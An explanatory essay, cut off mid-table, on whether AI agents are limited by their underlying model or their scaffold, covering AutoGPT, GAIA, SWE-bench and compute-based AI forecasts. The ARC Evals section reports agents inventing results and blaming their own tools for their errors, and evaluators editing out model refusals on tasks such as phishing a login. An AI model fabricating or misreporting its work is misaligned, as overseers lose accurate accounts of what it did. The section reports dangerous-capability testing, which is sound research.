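# Is AI agent performance limited by the underlying model? The evidence and what it means for compute-based forecasts

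## The underlying model, the scaffold and the forecasting question

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task over many steps, such as searching the web, running programs or editing files, and chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text that takes in text and produces more. The network cannot open a file or run a search on its own, so ordinary software around it, which developers call a scaffold or a harness, does these things. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a model paired with a harness.

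An agent can fail or improve because of either the underlying model or the scaffold, which is the software around it. People who build agents disagree about which matters more, and this disagreement matters for forecasting. One influential method for forecasting when very powerful AI will arrive estimates how much computation it would take to train a single model, and then when somebody could afford it. This method does not account for the scaffold.

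### One task through a ReAct loop

The simplest scaffold in wide use is the ReAct loop (from "reason" and "act"), which Yao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). An agent normally has a set *A* of actions it can take in its environment. ReAct enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language, so the model can also write a thought. A thought adds to the text from which the model produces its next action, but changes nothing in the outside world.

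*Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on language models for 3D printing, gives the step in symbols. At time *t*, the model has a context *c*ₜ, which holds all earlier actions and their results. The model writes a thought into the context, then chooses an action *a*ₜ with probability π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ). The environment returns an observation *o*ₜ, which also joins the context, and the cycle repeats. In this paper, the model can search for an entity, look up a string, or finish with an answer.

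Suppose an agent with those three actions is asked how old the architect of the Sydney Opera House was when the building opened. In this invented run, the scaffold sends the model a prompt with the question, a description of the three commands and a worked example or two. The model writes that it needs the architect's name and the opening date, and then the line search[Sydney Opera House]. At this point the model has only written text. The scaffold recognises the command, runs the search, pastes the top of the article under what the model wrote, and calls the model again with all of that text. The context now contains the architect's name, Jørn Utzon, and the opening date, 20 October 1973. The model writes that it still needs a birth date, then search[Jørn Utzon], and the scaffold pastes in text that gives the date as 9 April 1918. On the third call the model does the subtraction, checks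 that April comes before October, and writes finish[55]. The scaffold recognises the finish command, stops the loop and returns 55.

The model chose what to look up and in what order, did the arithmetic and decided when to stop, while the scaffold supplied the prompt, ran the searches, pasted in the results and repeated the process. If the model writes "let me look up the opera house" but leaves out the command, a strict scaffold finds nothing to execute and the run ends. A more forgiving scaffold sends back an error message and the run continues. A better model would have included the command, so either part could have prevented this failure, and it is a bit arbitrary to say which one caused it. The scaffold can do less about some other failures. If the model repeats the same search ten times because it cannot work out what it is missing, the scaffold can stop the run, but that doesn't produce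 the answer.

### What a scaffold can add

Modern scaffolds do much more than this. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed agents' results on a public leaderboard, list what scaffolds commonly manage. Tools include a command line, a file editor, a search engine and connections to other programs. Memory is a store outside the model's context, with rules for what goes in and what comes out. Context compaction is needed because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a task of several hundred steps exceeds that limit, the scaffold has the model summarise the older steps and replaces them with the summary. Anything the summary omits is lost unless it is stored in memory.

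Other parts of the scaffold shape how the model approaches a task. A planning prompt makes the model write out its steps before acting. A skills document gives it prewritten instructions for that type of task. For self-review, the scaffold calls the model again with its own draft and a request to find the mistakes. The scaffold can also give part of the task to a sub-agent (another model, or the same model with an empty context), which returns only the result.

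A scaffold can also use sampling and voting, running the same task several times and picking one answer. How much this helps depends on the model. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a reliable check such as a test suite can recognise a correct result, the scaffold succeeds within *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Five attempts raise the success rate to 83% when *p* = 0.3, but only to 5% when *p* = 0.01, and they do nothing when *p* = 0. Without a check, the scaffold can take a majority vote, but this can make results worse. On a yes-or-no question, three independent votes raise a model's accuracy from 60% to about 65%, but lower it from 40% to about 35%.

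Guo and colleagues sort the same material by function into observation, context, control, action, state, and verification or governance. Many of these parts require extra inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model. A plain scaffold and an elaborate one therefore often differ in compute as well as design, and a comparison that ignores compute confuses the effects of the two.

### Two senses of "base model"

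The claim that agents are limited by their model often appears as "limited by the base model", but "base model" has two senses. In machine learning, it often means a network that has only gone through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Writers on agents tend to use it for whatever model the scaffold calls. Guo and colleagues use it this way when they credit SWE-agent, an early coding agent, with large gains "under a fixed base model", meaning that the interface changed while the model stayed the same.

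The two senses can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a company trains a pretrained network further by reinforcement learning on thousands of programming tasks, and its agent's score doubles in an unchanged scaffold. In the narrow sense the base model did not change, so it cannot have been the limit, whereas in the loose sense the base model improved and raised the score. The loose sense is the useful one for the bottleneck question because it separates the trained weights from the software around them, which is the division an outside developer works with. The *underlying model* is therefore the trained model that a scaffold calls, including all its post-training, meaning every stage of training after the first. If a scaffold calls several different models, the underlying model is the set of them.

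### Dating AI by the cost of one training run

Compute-anchored forecasting predicts when a future AI system will arrive by estimating how much computation is needed to train it and when that much will be affordable. The best-known example is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. TAI stands for transformative AI, which the organisation defines as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution (Muehlhauser, *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*). Holden Karnofsky's plain-language summary on Cold Takes, *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes the method as two questions: how much would it cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks humans do, and when will that be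 cheap enough for someone to do it?

The definition of transformative AI allows for one program or many, but Cotra's calculation is based on a single trained model. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described this model as something like GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) but far more capable, so that it would transform the economy if many copies were in use everywhere. She uses the date when the computation to train it becomes affordable as a proxy for the date of transformative AI. "Transformative" here means a tenfold rise in the rate of growth, so that the world economy doubles about every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five.

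That is a lot to ask of one model. For a single model to do it alone, Cotra thinks, it would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. It could then automate a wide range of jobs, or it could act as an automated scientist and speed up research on other transformative technologies by much more than ten times. The training computation for such a model is

Training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

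where FLOP are floating-point operations, the basic unit of arithmetic in computing. *F* is the computation the model performs per subjective second, a second of its running at human speed. *H* is the effective horizon, roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether one version of it does better than another. *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and *KP*^α is how many stretches of length *H* the training needs.

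Her own small example shows the formula at work. Take a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. The horizon is an hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. The model runs at 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and has about 3 billion parameters, and with *K* = 1,700 and α = 0.8 it needs some 65 billion training episodes. The product is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. (The printed calculation has 10¹¹ in the place of the parameter count, but the result only comes out with 3 billion.)

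For the transformative model, *F* is about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and *H* could be anything from a second to several years. She therefore assigns weights to six hypotheses, each based on a biological quantity.

| Hypothesis | What sets the amount of computation | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to about age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
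| Short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network, typical horizon about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, horizon of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A roughly brain-sized network, typical horizon about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A roughly brain-sized network, typical horizon about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

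The remaining 10% is the probability that even the evolution figure is too low. For comparison, training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP.

The second step compares two curves. The computation required falls over time as algorithms improve, and the computation available rises as chips get cheaper and developers spend more. The median estimate for the year the curves cross was 2052. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer plausible, and Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022. The question about scaffolds comes from the framework, which has held up better than the date.

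Cotra considered systems made of several parts. She told Filan that hand-written code combined with a range of specialised models might transform the economy before anyone could train a single model to do it alone, so the real date could be earlier than the calculated one. (Eric Drexler had already described an economy of many specialised AI services, a picture that *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* faults for neglecting general-purpose foundation models.) Cotra's report also contains something close to a scaffold. She suggests training a model to carry out short steps of reasoning, composing those steps repeatedly in a long chain or a tree search, and then training the model to imitate the output of the whole slow process. This composing happens during training, so its benefit ends up inside the one model and appears in the formula as a smaller *H*. The formula has no separate term for a scaffold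 that keeps composing steps after training, while the agent is working.

People disagree about whether the single-model proxy is a harmless simplification, partly because they use the same words for different claims.

### Three meanings of "bottlenecked by the model"

Let *S*(*m*, *s*) be the score that an agent with underlying model *m* and scaffold *s* gets on some set of tasks. "Agents are bottlenecked by the model" can then mean any of these:

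- The threshold claim: below some quality of *m*, the score stays under the pass mark whatever the scaffold.
- The differences claim: among agents available at one date, the choice of *m* explains more of the spread in scores than the choice of *s*.
- The growth claim: scores rise over the years mainly because *m* improves.

The threshold claim is interesting only for scaffolds that leave the hard part of the task to the model. If a scaffold contained a finished program that solves the task, and the model only had to run it, almost any model would pass. No sharp rule separates these two kinds of scaffold.

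The next table gives invented scores on one benchmark in three imaginary worlds. The pass mark is 40. Models A and B are on sale in year 1, and a newer model, C, comes out in year 2 together with a new scaffold. W is an older, weaker model.

| Agent | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, best scaffold of either year | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Year 1: A, plain scaffold | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Year 1: A, elaborate scaffold | 50 | 24 | 50 |
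| Year 1: B, plain scaffold | 24 | 50 | 24 |
| Year 1: B, elaborate scaffold | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Year 2: C, year 1's elaborate scaffold | 58 | 58 | 80 |
| Year 2: B, new scaffold | 80 | 80 | 58 |
| Year 2: C, new scaffold | 84 | 84 | 84 |

The best agent's score rises from 54 to 84 in every world, so someone who saw only the top of the leaderboard could not tell the worlds apart.

In World 1, only the threshold claim holds. W scores zero in every scaffold, but among the models above W, the choice of model makes little difference. Replacing A with B adds 4 points, while replacing the plain scaffold with the elaborate one adds 30. Scaffolds account for about 98% of the variance among the four agents of year 1, and the new scaffold accounts for 26 of the 30 points gained by year 2.

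World 2 supports only the differences claim. In year 1, the model makes nearly all the difference, since B beats A by 30 points in either scaffold. Model progress then stalls, and the growth comes from a much better scaffold. That scaffold also raises the weak model W above the pass mark.

In World 3, only the growth claim is true. Rival models at any one date are nearly equal, and the scaffold determines which agent scores highest. But all developers' models improve together from year to year, and 26 of the 30 points come from C. This is plausible, since competing companies often release models of similar strength within months of each other.

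Real numbers may not add up as neatly as the invented ones, because a new scaffold may improve a new model more than an old one. The shares of growth credited to the model and the scaffold would then depend on which change comes first in the calculation.

Each claim also needs different evidence. To support the threshold claim, researchers have to try hard to get a weak model to succeed, and even if every scaffold so far has failed, the next one might work. Testing the growth claim requires running old models in new scaffolds and new models in old ones. The differences claim looks like the easiest to test, because researchers only need to run several models in each of several scaffolds, but the result depends heavily on which ones they include. For example, adding a five-year-old model increases the share of the variance explained by models, while adding a scaffold without tools increases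 the share explained by scaffolds.

Gundlach and colleagues used results for 18 models on several agent benchmarks. They first predicted scores from the benchmark and the price of the run, which gave an adjusted *R*² (the share of variance explained, with a penalty for extra variables) of 0.519. Adding the identity of the scaffold then improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model did. This finding is about agents at equal cost, which limits how strongly it counts against the differences claim, though it seems to contradict it. Holding price fixed probably removes some of the difference between strong and weak models, because strong models tend to cost more to run. All 18 were also frontier models, which narrows the range of quality. The finding doesn't affect the threshold and growth claims.

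The differences claim is nearly irrelevant to a compute-anchored forecast. If *m*(*C*) is the best model that can be trained with compute *C* using the algorithms available at the time, and τ is a transformative level of performance, then the compute required is the smallest *C* for which *S*(*m*(*C*), *s*) reaches τ, which depends on *s*. Leaving out *s* means assuming that no available scaffold would get a model trained with much less compute to τ, which is a threshold claim about tasks that no agent has yet done. The growth claim is weaker support than it looks, because a model can also improve through better data or better post-training with little extra compute. Cotra accounts for better algorithms by letting the required compute fall over time. Better scaffolds would have to be included in the same way, as a second reason for the required compute to fall, and someone would have to measure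 how fast they reduce it.

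## AutoGPT and BabyAGI in 2023

The dispute over models and scaffolds reached a wide public in spring 2023, when two small open-source programs ran GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, in a loop to pursue a goal. Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March, and Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) on 2 April. Both programs call existing models, as Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* stressed at the time, so anything they added to GPT-4 came from the scaffold.

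### How the two programs worked

BabyAGI is the simpler of the two. The user writes an objective and a first task, according to IBM's *What is BabyAGI?*, and starts the program, which then repeats four steps:

1. Execution. The program takes the first task on its list and sends it to the model, along with the objective and any stored results that look relevant. The model writes a result.
2. Storage. The program saves that result in a vector database.
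3. Task creation. The program shows the model the result and asks what new tasks would bring the objective closer.
4. Reprioritisation. The model puts the open tasks in a new order, and the cycle starts again.

A vector database stores each text as a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects. To recall something, the program converts the current task into numbers and fetches the stored texts whose numbers are closest. The same model completes the tasks and generates new ones, as Aspiring for Intelligence's *Dawn of the Agents* explains, so nothing independent checks the work or the plan.

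Suppose the objective is to find the cheapest way to send a 20-kilogram parcel from Leeds to Oslo, and the first task is to make a plan. The model lists a few carriers, then adds two tasks, finding each carrier's price and checking the customs rules, and puts the prices first. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) reported that Nakajima's original version did not act on its own answers. On the next cycle, it therefore could not visit the carriers' websites to find the prices. The model could only make up plausible prices, which the program would store as results for later tasks to build on. Other developers soon made versions with real tools. The run might also never end, because if every result suggests two new tasks and the program completes one per cycle, the list keeps growing.

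AutoGPT plans one step at a time, like a ReAct loop, and differs mainly in its memory. *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations*, an April 2023 technical comparison by LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for linking prompts, explains that AutoGPT's goals were too open-ended and its runs too long for the program to send the model every earlier step. AutoGPT therefore stored the steps in a vector database and retrieved the ones most similar to the current situation. Searching by similarity can miss relevant information. For example, if the user wants the parcel to arrive by Friday, a search for texts about carriers' prices may well not retrieve that requirement.

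The toolkit's developers had noticed that agents working one step at a time sometimes forgot their objective after a few steps. They guessed that BabyAGI's explicit task list would help by keeping a record of progress, but they had only anecdotal evidence.

### What people hoped for, and what they got

Nakajima originally wanted to automate a whole start-up company with GPT-4. Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI* described such agents as a possibly important step towards AI systems that work without human involvement. Within about two weeks AutoGPT was the top trending project on GitHub, the site where developers share code. People posted videos of agents looking for sales leads, and others used them to research products, prepare podcasts and debug software. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, told Kahn that language models were quite limited but agents built on them were potentially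 much more powerful.

The videos were a poor guide to reliability, since people rarely post the runs that fail. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On AutoGPT*, written at the height of the excitement, also relayed complaints about agents that got stuck in loops or lost focus. Some of these users lacked access to GPT-4 and ran AutoGPT on the weaker GPT-3.5, so their complaints are weak evidence about GPT-4. Cost was a problem with either model, because OpenAI charged for every call and an agent stuck in a loop kept making them. Etzioni considered accidental bills the most immediate risk. IBM now describes BabyAGI as more of an educational sandbox than a tool for real work.

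### How small errors add up

Even a fairly reliable model can make a very unreliable agent. If a task takes *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one failed step ruins the task, the agent succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% reliability per step, a 20-step task succeeds 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. *How AI Agents might practically work*, by jsr6720, quotes the writer Chip Huyen's calculation that at 95% per step, the success rate over 100 steps is 0.6%. At 99%, it would be about 37%.

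An agent that gets each step right with probability *p* has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps. This is about 13 steps when *p* is 95% and about 69 when it is 99%. When errors are rare, the formula is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a fifth lets the agent handle tasks about five times as long. An improvement that is barely noticeable in a single answer can therefore make a useless agent useful.

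The value of *p* depends on the whole agent, including the scaffold, so GPT-4's mistakes per step may not fully explain the failures. Suppose the model gets 5% of its steps wrong, and the scaffold runs a test after each step that lets the model catch and repair four mistakes out of five. Only 1% of steps then stay wrong, and the agent can handle 69 steps instead of 13 with the same model. The assumption that steps fail independently is also doubtful, because an agent in a loop makes the same mistake every time, and a wrong result in the context makes the next step more likely to fail.

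### AutoGPT on the GAIA benchmark

AutoGPT got a proper test in November 2023, when *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) introduced 466 questions that are easy for people to understand but tedious to answer, each with one short correct answer. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and usually no more than five steps. One asks how many patients enrolled in a particular 2018 acne trial, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can need any number of steps and tools.

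| Percentage correct | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| AutoGPT using GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Search engine, first page of results | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |

The human scores are slightly inflated, because the people who produced them were also checking the questions, and the team fixed or dropped many questions those people disagreed on. The gap is far too big for this to matter much.

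AutoGPT answered only one of the 245 Level 2 questions correctly. GPT-4 alone got about six, mostly because it remembered facts that a person would have looked up. So adding AutoGPT's tools, memory and loop to GPT-4 made it worse on these questions. Over all three levels, AutoGPT answered about 4.7% correctly and GPT-4 alone about 4.2%. AutoGPT was also much slower, taking nearly eight minutes on a Level 1 question, compared with about eleven seconds for GPT-4 alone. Mialon and colleagues suspected that AutoGPT's poor results came from the prompts and settings it used when it called GPT-4, and wanted to test it again.

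GPT-4 with plugins, add-ons that let it browse the web, read files or run code, did much better. But a researcher chose the plugins for each question by guessing which abilities it needed, and an agent is supposed to make that choice itself as part of its planning. The team treats the score as an estimate of what GPT-4 could do if its tools were stable and selected automatically.

The plugin scores fall about as fast as compounding error would predict. If Level 2 questions take twice as many steps as Level 1 questions, a success rate of 30.3% should drop to its square, 9.2%, and the actual figure was 9.7%. The match may be partly luck, since Level 2 questions also call for more kinds of tool. People's scores fall less than compounding error would predict. Squaring their Level 1 score of 93.9% gives 88%, but they scored 91.8% on Level 2, presumably because they notice many of their mistakes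 and go back to fix them.

Later agents built on GPT-4 did far better than AutoGPT. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists average scores on GAIA's private test set of 5% for AutoGPT and 24% for FRIDAY, a newer agent that also uses GPT-4. The two agents may have used different versions of GPT-4, but GPT-4 Turbo alone scored only 6.7% on that set, so most of FRIDAY's advantage must have come from its scaffold. FRIDAY still solved only 6% of the Level 3 questions.

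### The ARC Evals study

ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, looked at longer tasks. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) asked how close agents were to being able to earn money, copy themselves to new computers and adapt when a plan failed. They wrote 12 tasks that they considered easier than doing this. The easiest was to find a password in a computer's files. Harder ones included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, installing a language model on a rented server, and using a fake email to get a consenting student's university login.

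Each of four agents tried each task once, for a total of 48 runs. The agents worked in a loop much like ReAct. A person watched every run, simulated any step that would have affected outsiders, and edited the model's text when it refused to continue, because the study was about ability, not willingness. The results table identifies the agents only by number, but the paper's worked examples show which agent each number refers to.

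| Agent | Underlying model | Scaffold | Completed | Partly completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-simple | Released GPT-4 | Shell commands and written reasoning | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4-delegate | Released GPT-4 | Also Python, web search, a browser and sub-agents | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4-early-delegate | Pre-release GPT-4 | Nearly the same, with a shorter context | 1 | 1 |
| Claude-assistant | Anthropic's Claude 1.3 | Similar tools, with a much longer context | 2 | 0 |

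The agents completed 9 runs, partly completed 3 and failed 36. All four found the password. At least one made a phone call through an online service, listed the day's most-read BBC articles, and found an election figure on Wikipedia. None completed any of the other eight tasks.

Many runs ended in loops, including more than half of one agent's failed tasks. Agents also invented results, including the names and email addresses of supposed new employees, and blamed their login details for errors in their own code.

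In the fake-email task, GPT-4-delegate took more than a hundred actions. It asked a sub-agent to research the student but left out the student's university, and the sub-agent researched someone else with the same name. The agent then summarised the university's login page and built its copy from the summary, so the copy looked nothing like the original. Finally, it tried to sign up for web hosting and got stuck clicking the wrong part of the page. Both the model and the scaffold contributed to the first mistake. The scaffold starts each sub-agent with an empty context, and GPT-4 did not include the information the sub-agent needed to identify the student.

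### Was GPT-4 too weak?

One explanation is that GPT-4 wasn't good enough to run an agent, whatever the software. Other possible explanations include badly designed tools, a context window that was too short, crude memory, and a model that nobody had trained to work as an agent.

Bad tools clearly account for some of the failures. AutoGPT's Level 2 score and FRIDAY's lead over AutoGPT are hard to explain otherwise. Kinniment and colleagues also tried to prevent some mistakes by adding a single sentence to the prompt. For example, GPT-4 kept using a command that summarises files on web pages, so they added that the command does not work on web addresses. But GPT-4-delegate still failed eight of twelve tasks with tools that its developers had corrected in this way.

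A short context must also have hurt performance, since it forced AutoGPT to rely on retrieval, but it can't fully explain the failures. Claude-assistant could read about 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), roughly three times as many as the released GPT-4 in the same study, and completed only two tasks. Claude 1.3 may have been weaker than GPT-4 in other ways, so a longer context might still have helped GPT-4. The agents also lost track of login details and goals, but neither study changed the memory system while keeping everything else fixed, so we can't tell how much poor memory hurt their performance.

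A lack of relevant training is another possible explanation. The prompt in the GPT-4 scaffolds included the false statement that the model "has been fine-tuned to use this scaffolding". Nobody had trained it on long runs of commands, results and repairs. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord describes 2018 to 2023 as the period when developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for finishing a task, came later.

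The ARC Evals study contains a small experiment on this point. GPT-4-early-delegate and GPT-4-delegate had nearly the same scaffold, but OpenAI had trained the second model further to be helpful and harmless. GPT-4-delegate completed four tasks and the earlier version completed one, although the extra training was not aimed at agents. But the context also grew, from about 6,000 words to about 32,000 tokens, which may explain some of the improvement. With one run per task, the difference of three tasks could also be chance. So could the difference between GPT-4-simple and GPT-4-delegate, in which a better scaffold took the same model from two completed tasks to four.

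The best evidence that GPT-4 was part of the problem came later, when equally simple loops began to work well with newer models. If the loop was good enough for a 2025 model, its design cannot have been the only problem in 2023. Scores on GAIA also rose. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 64.8% for Claude Opus 4 on the benchmark's public questions, and about 50% for GPT-4.1 in each of two scaffolds. These scores are weaker evidence than the success of the simple loops, because the scaffolds were also new and the answers to the public questions had been online since 2023.

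So the failures of 2023 were at least partly due to the underlying model, including its post-training. But the later success of simple loops can't show what the newer models had that GPT-4 lacked. They had more raw ability from bigger or better pretraining, and many had also been trained on agentic tasks with reinforcement learning. Either could make each step more reliable, with the same effect on the agent's score. Telling them apart would require giving agentic training to only one of two copies of a pretrained network, then running both in the same loop.

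The two possibilities lead to different forecasts. If GPT-4 lacked raw ability, useful agents required a better pretrained model, and the cost of a bigger training run is a reasonable guide to when they would arrive. If it mainly lacked practice, a model pretrained with no more compute than GPT-4 could have run a useful agent in 2023, had anyone worked out how to train one.

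## Three years of SWE-bench scores

The 2023 tests covered too few combinations of model and scaffold to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. A much longer record began that October, when Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) published *SWE-bench*, a set of 2,294 real programming problems. The best model at the time solved about 2% of them. By September 2026 the best agent solved 97% of a cleaned-up subset.

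### A real issue, a patch and hidden tests

Each problem starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request posted on GitHub for one of 12 popular Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. Hidden tests then grade the patch. Some of these tests failed before the human developers' fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. Others passed both before and after, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else. The problem counts as solved only if the patch passes all the tests.

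OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, an algebra library. A user reported that the function kernS crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the hidden test checks that the function returns 2x/(x − 1). Finding the fault is often harder than this example suggests, because the average project has about 438,000 lines of code and the average human fix changes 33 lines.

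Jimenez and colleagues got their first scores with a very simple scaffold. A search program picked files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote a patch in one go, without running anything. Anthropic's Claude 2 solved the most issues, 1.96%. Poor search was only part of the problem. When the researchers gave Claude 2 just the code that the human fix had changed, with 15 lines on either side, it still solved only 5.9%.

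### From SWE-agent to mini-SWE-agent

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent of the same name, a ReAct loop with commands designed for a language model. People normally work on code through a graphical editor or a shell, where they type commands. Yang and colleagues found that models got lost in the shell's long outputs and made edits that failed without warning. SWE-agent's search commands therefore return at most 50 results, and a search with more matches returns only a request to narrow it. A file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, and the edit command rejects changes that contain syntax errors.

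On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% with only a shell and 18.0% with this interface. The paper's introduction gives a gain of 10.7 points, which matches the gap over a weaker shell agent that had no worked example to imitate. Some tools lowered the score. A search command that showed results one at a time led the model to look through every match, and it solved 12.0%, compared with 15.7% with no search commands.

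The interface also changed which model scored higher. With retrieval on the full benchmark, Claude 3 Opus solved 3.8% and GPT-4 Turbo 1.3%. With SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% and Claude 3 Opus 10.5%. The team had designed the interface around GPT-4 Turbo, which may explain the reversal.

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, removed the loop altogether. Their program takes every issue through the same stages, and the model never decides what to do next:

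1. Localisation. The model reads a list of the project's files and names the suspicious ones, then reads outlines of those files, then picks places to edit. It makes this last choice four times.
2. Repair. For each of the four choices, the model writes 10 patches, which makes 40 in total.
3. Validation. The model writes a test that should reproduce the bug. The program keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests and pass the new one, then submits the most common patch among them.

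With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.70 per issue, while SWE-agent solved 18.3% at $2.53. Xia and colleagues argued that models of the time were easily confused when they had to choose 30 or 40 actions in a row. Part of Agentless's lead must also come from choosing among 40 patches. Its test-writing stage was quite weak, since the correct fix passed the model's test on only 94 of the 300 issues.

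By 2025, models had become much better at choosing their own actions, and SWE-agent's developers wrote mini-SWE-agent to find out how little software the models now needed. It gives the model only a shell. The agent itself is about 100 lines of Python, although *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) puts the program at about 9,000. SWE-bench's site lists a July 2025 score of 65% for mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human developers had screened. More elaborate agents were scoring about 70% at the time.

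The best reported score on Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. In September, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI, which tests models independently, has stopped running the benchmark on new models because it is saturated.

### Model gains and scaffold gains on one scale

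Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing these gains. An agent that goes from 50% to 60% eliminates a fifth of its failures, while one that goes from 85% to 95% eliminates two thirds, and an agent at 95% can't gain ten points at all. A common remedy is to use the logit of the success rate *p*, which is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. The logit has no ceiling, so a gain near 100% can still be large.

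The retrieval figures below come from Yang and colleagues, the Agentless comparison from Xia and colleagues, and all the mini-SWE-agent scores from Vals AI.

| Kept fixed | Changed | Problems | Score (%) | Points | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Retrieval to SWE-agent | Full | 1.3 to 12.5 | 11.2 | 2.37 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Retrieval to SWE-agent | Full | 3.8 to 10.5 | 6.7 | 1.09 |
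| GPT-4o | SWE-agent to Agentless | Lite | 18.3 to 32.0 | 13.7 | 0.74 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | Verified | 54.4 to 76.4 | 22.0 | 1.00 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 | Verified | 76.4 to 97.0 | 20.6 | 2.30 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Qwen 3.6 27B to Qwen 3.8 27B | Verified | 70.0 to 86.0 | 16.0 | 0.97 |

Replacing SWE-agent with Agentless raised GPT-4o's score by 0.74 logits, about three quarters of the gain from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. The gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 was slightly smaller than that Gemini gain in percentage points, but more than twice as large in logits. A 0.74-logit gain from a scaffold would add about 11 points to a model scoring 76.4% but only 1.5 points to one scoring 97%, so scaffolds could seem to stop mattering as models improve, even if they help as much as before in logits.

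Logits have their own weakness, because a few problems can shift them a lot when scores are near 100%. Five more solved problems would take Opus 5 from 97% to 98%, a gain of 0.42 logits. The result also depends on which pair of models is compared. Moving from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 in the same scaffold gained only 0.34 logits, less than half the gain from Agentless.

The growth claim needs a comparison over a longer period, which we can make with agents that have only a shell. In 2024 such an agent solved 11.0% of Lite with GPT-4 Turbo, and in 2026 another solved 97.0% of Verified with Opus 5. That is a gain of about 5.6 logits, more than double the largest scaffold gain in the table. The cost per issue was similar, at $1.46 (averaged over solved issues) and $1.29. Verified isn't much easier than Lite, judging by GPT-4o with Agentless, which solved 33.2% of Verified in OpenAI's run. The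 two shell agents had different prompts, but these probably explain little of a gap this large. On these tasks, most of the growth since 2024 came from the underlying models.

The improvement may not have come from bigger training runs. Qwen 3.6 27B and Qwen 3.8 27B both have 27 billion parameters, but the newer model scored 0.97 logits higher in the same scaffold. It also outscored Opus 4.5, which had been one of the best models available less than a year earlier. The gain can't have come from more parameters. Better data and post-training are likely explanations, though Alibaba, which develops Qwen, may also have used more compute by training the newer model for longer.

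### Do good scaffolds still differ?

Several good scaffolds often produce nearly the same score with recent models. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a collection of published results, includes a February 2026 comparison with complete scores for five models. OpenHands is another open-source coding scaffold.

| Percentage solved | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
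|---|---|---|---|
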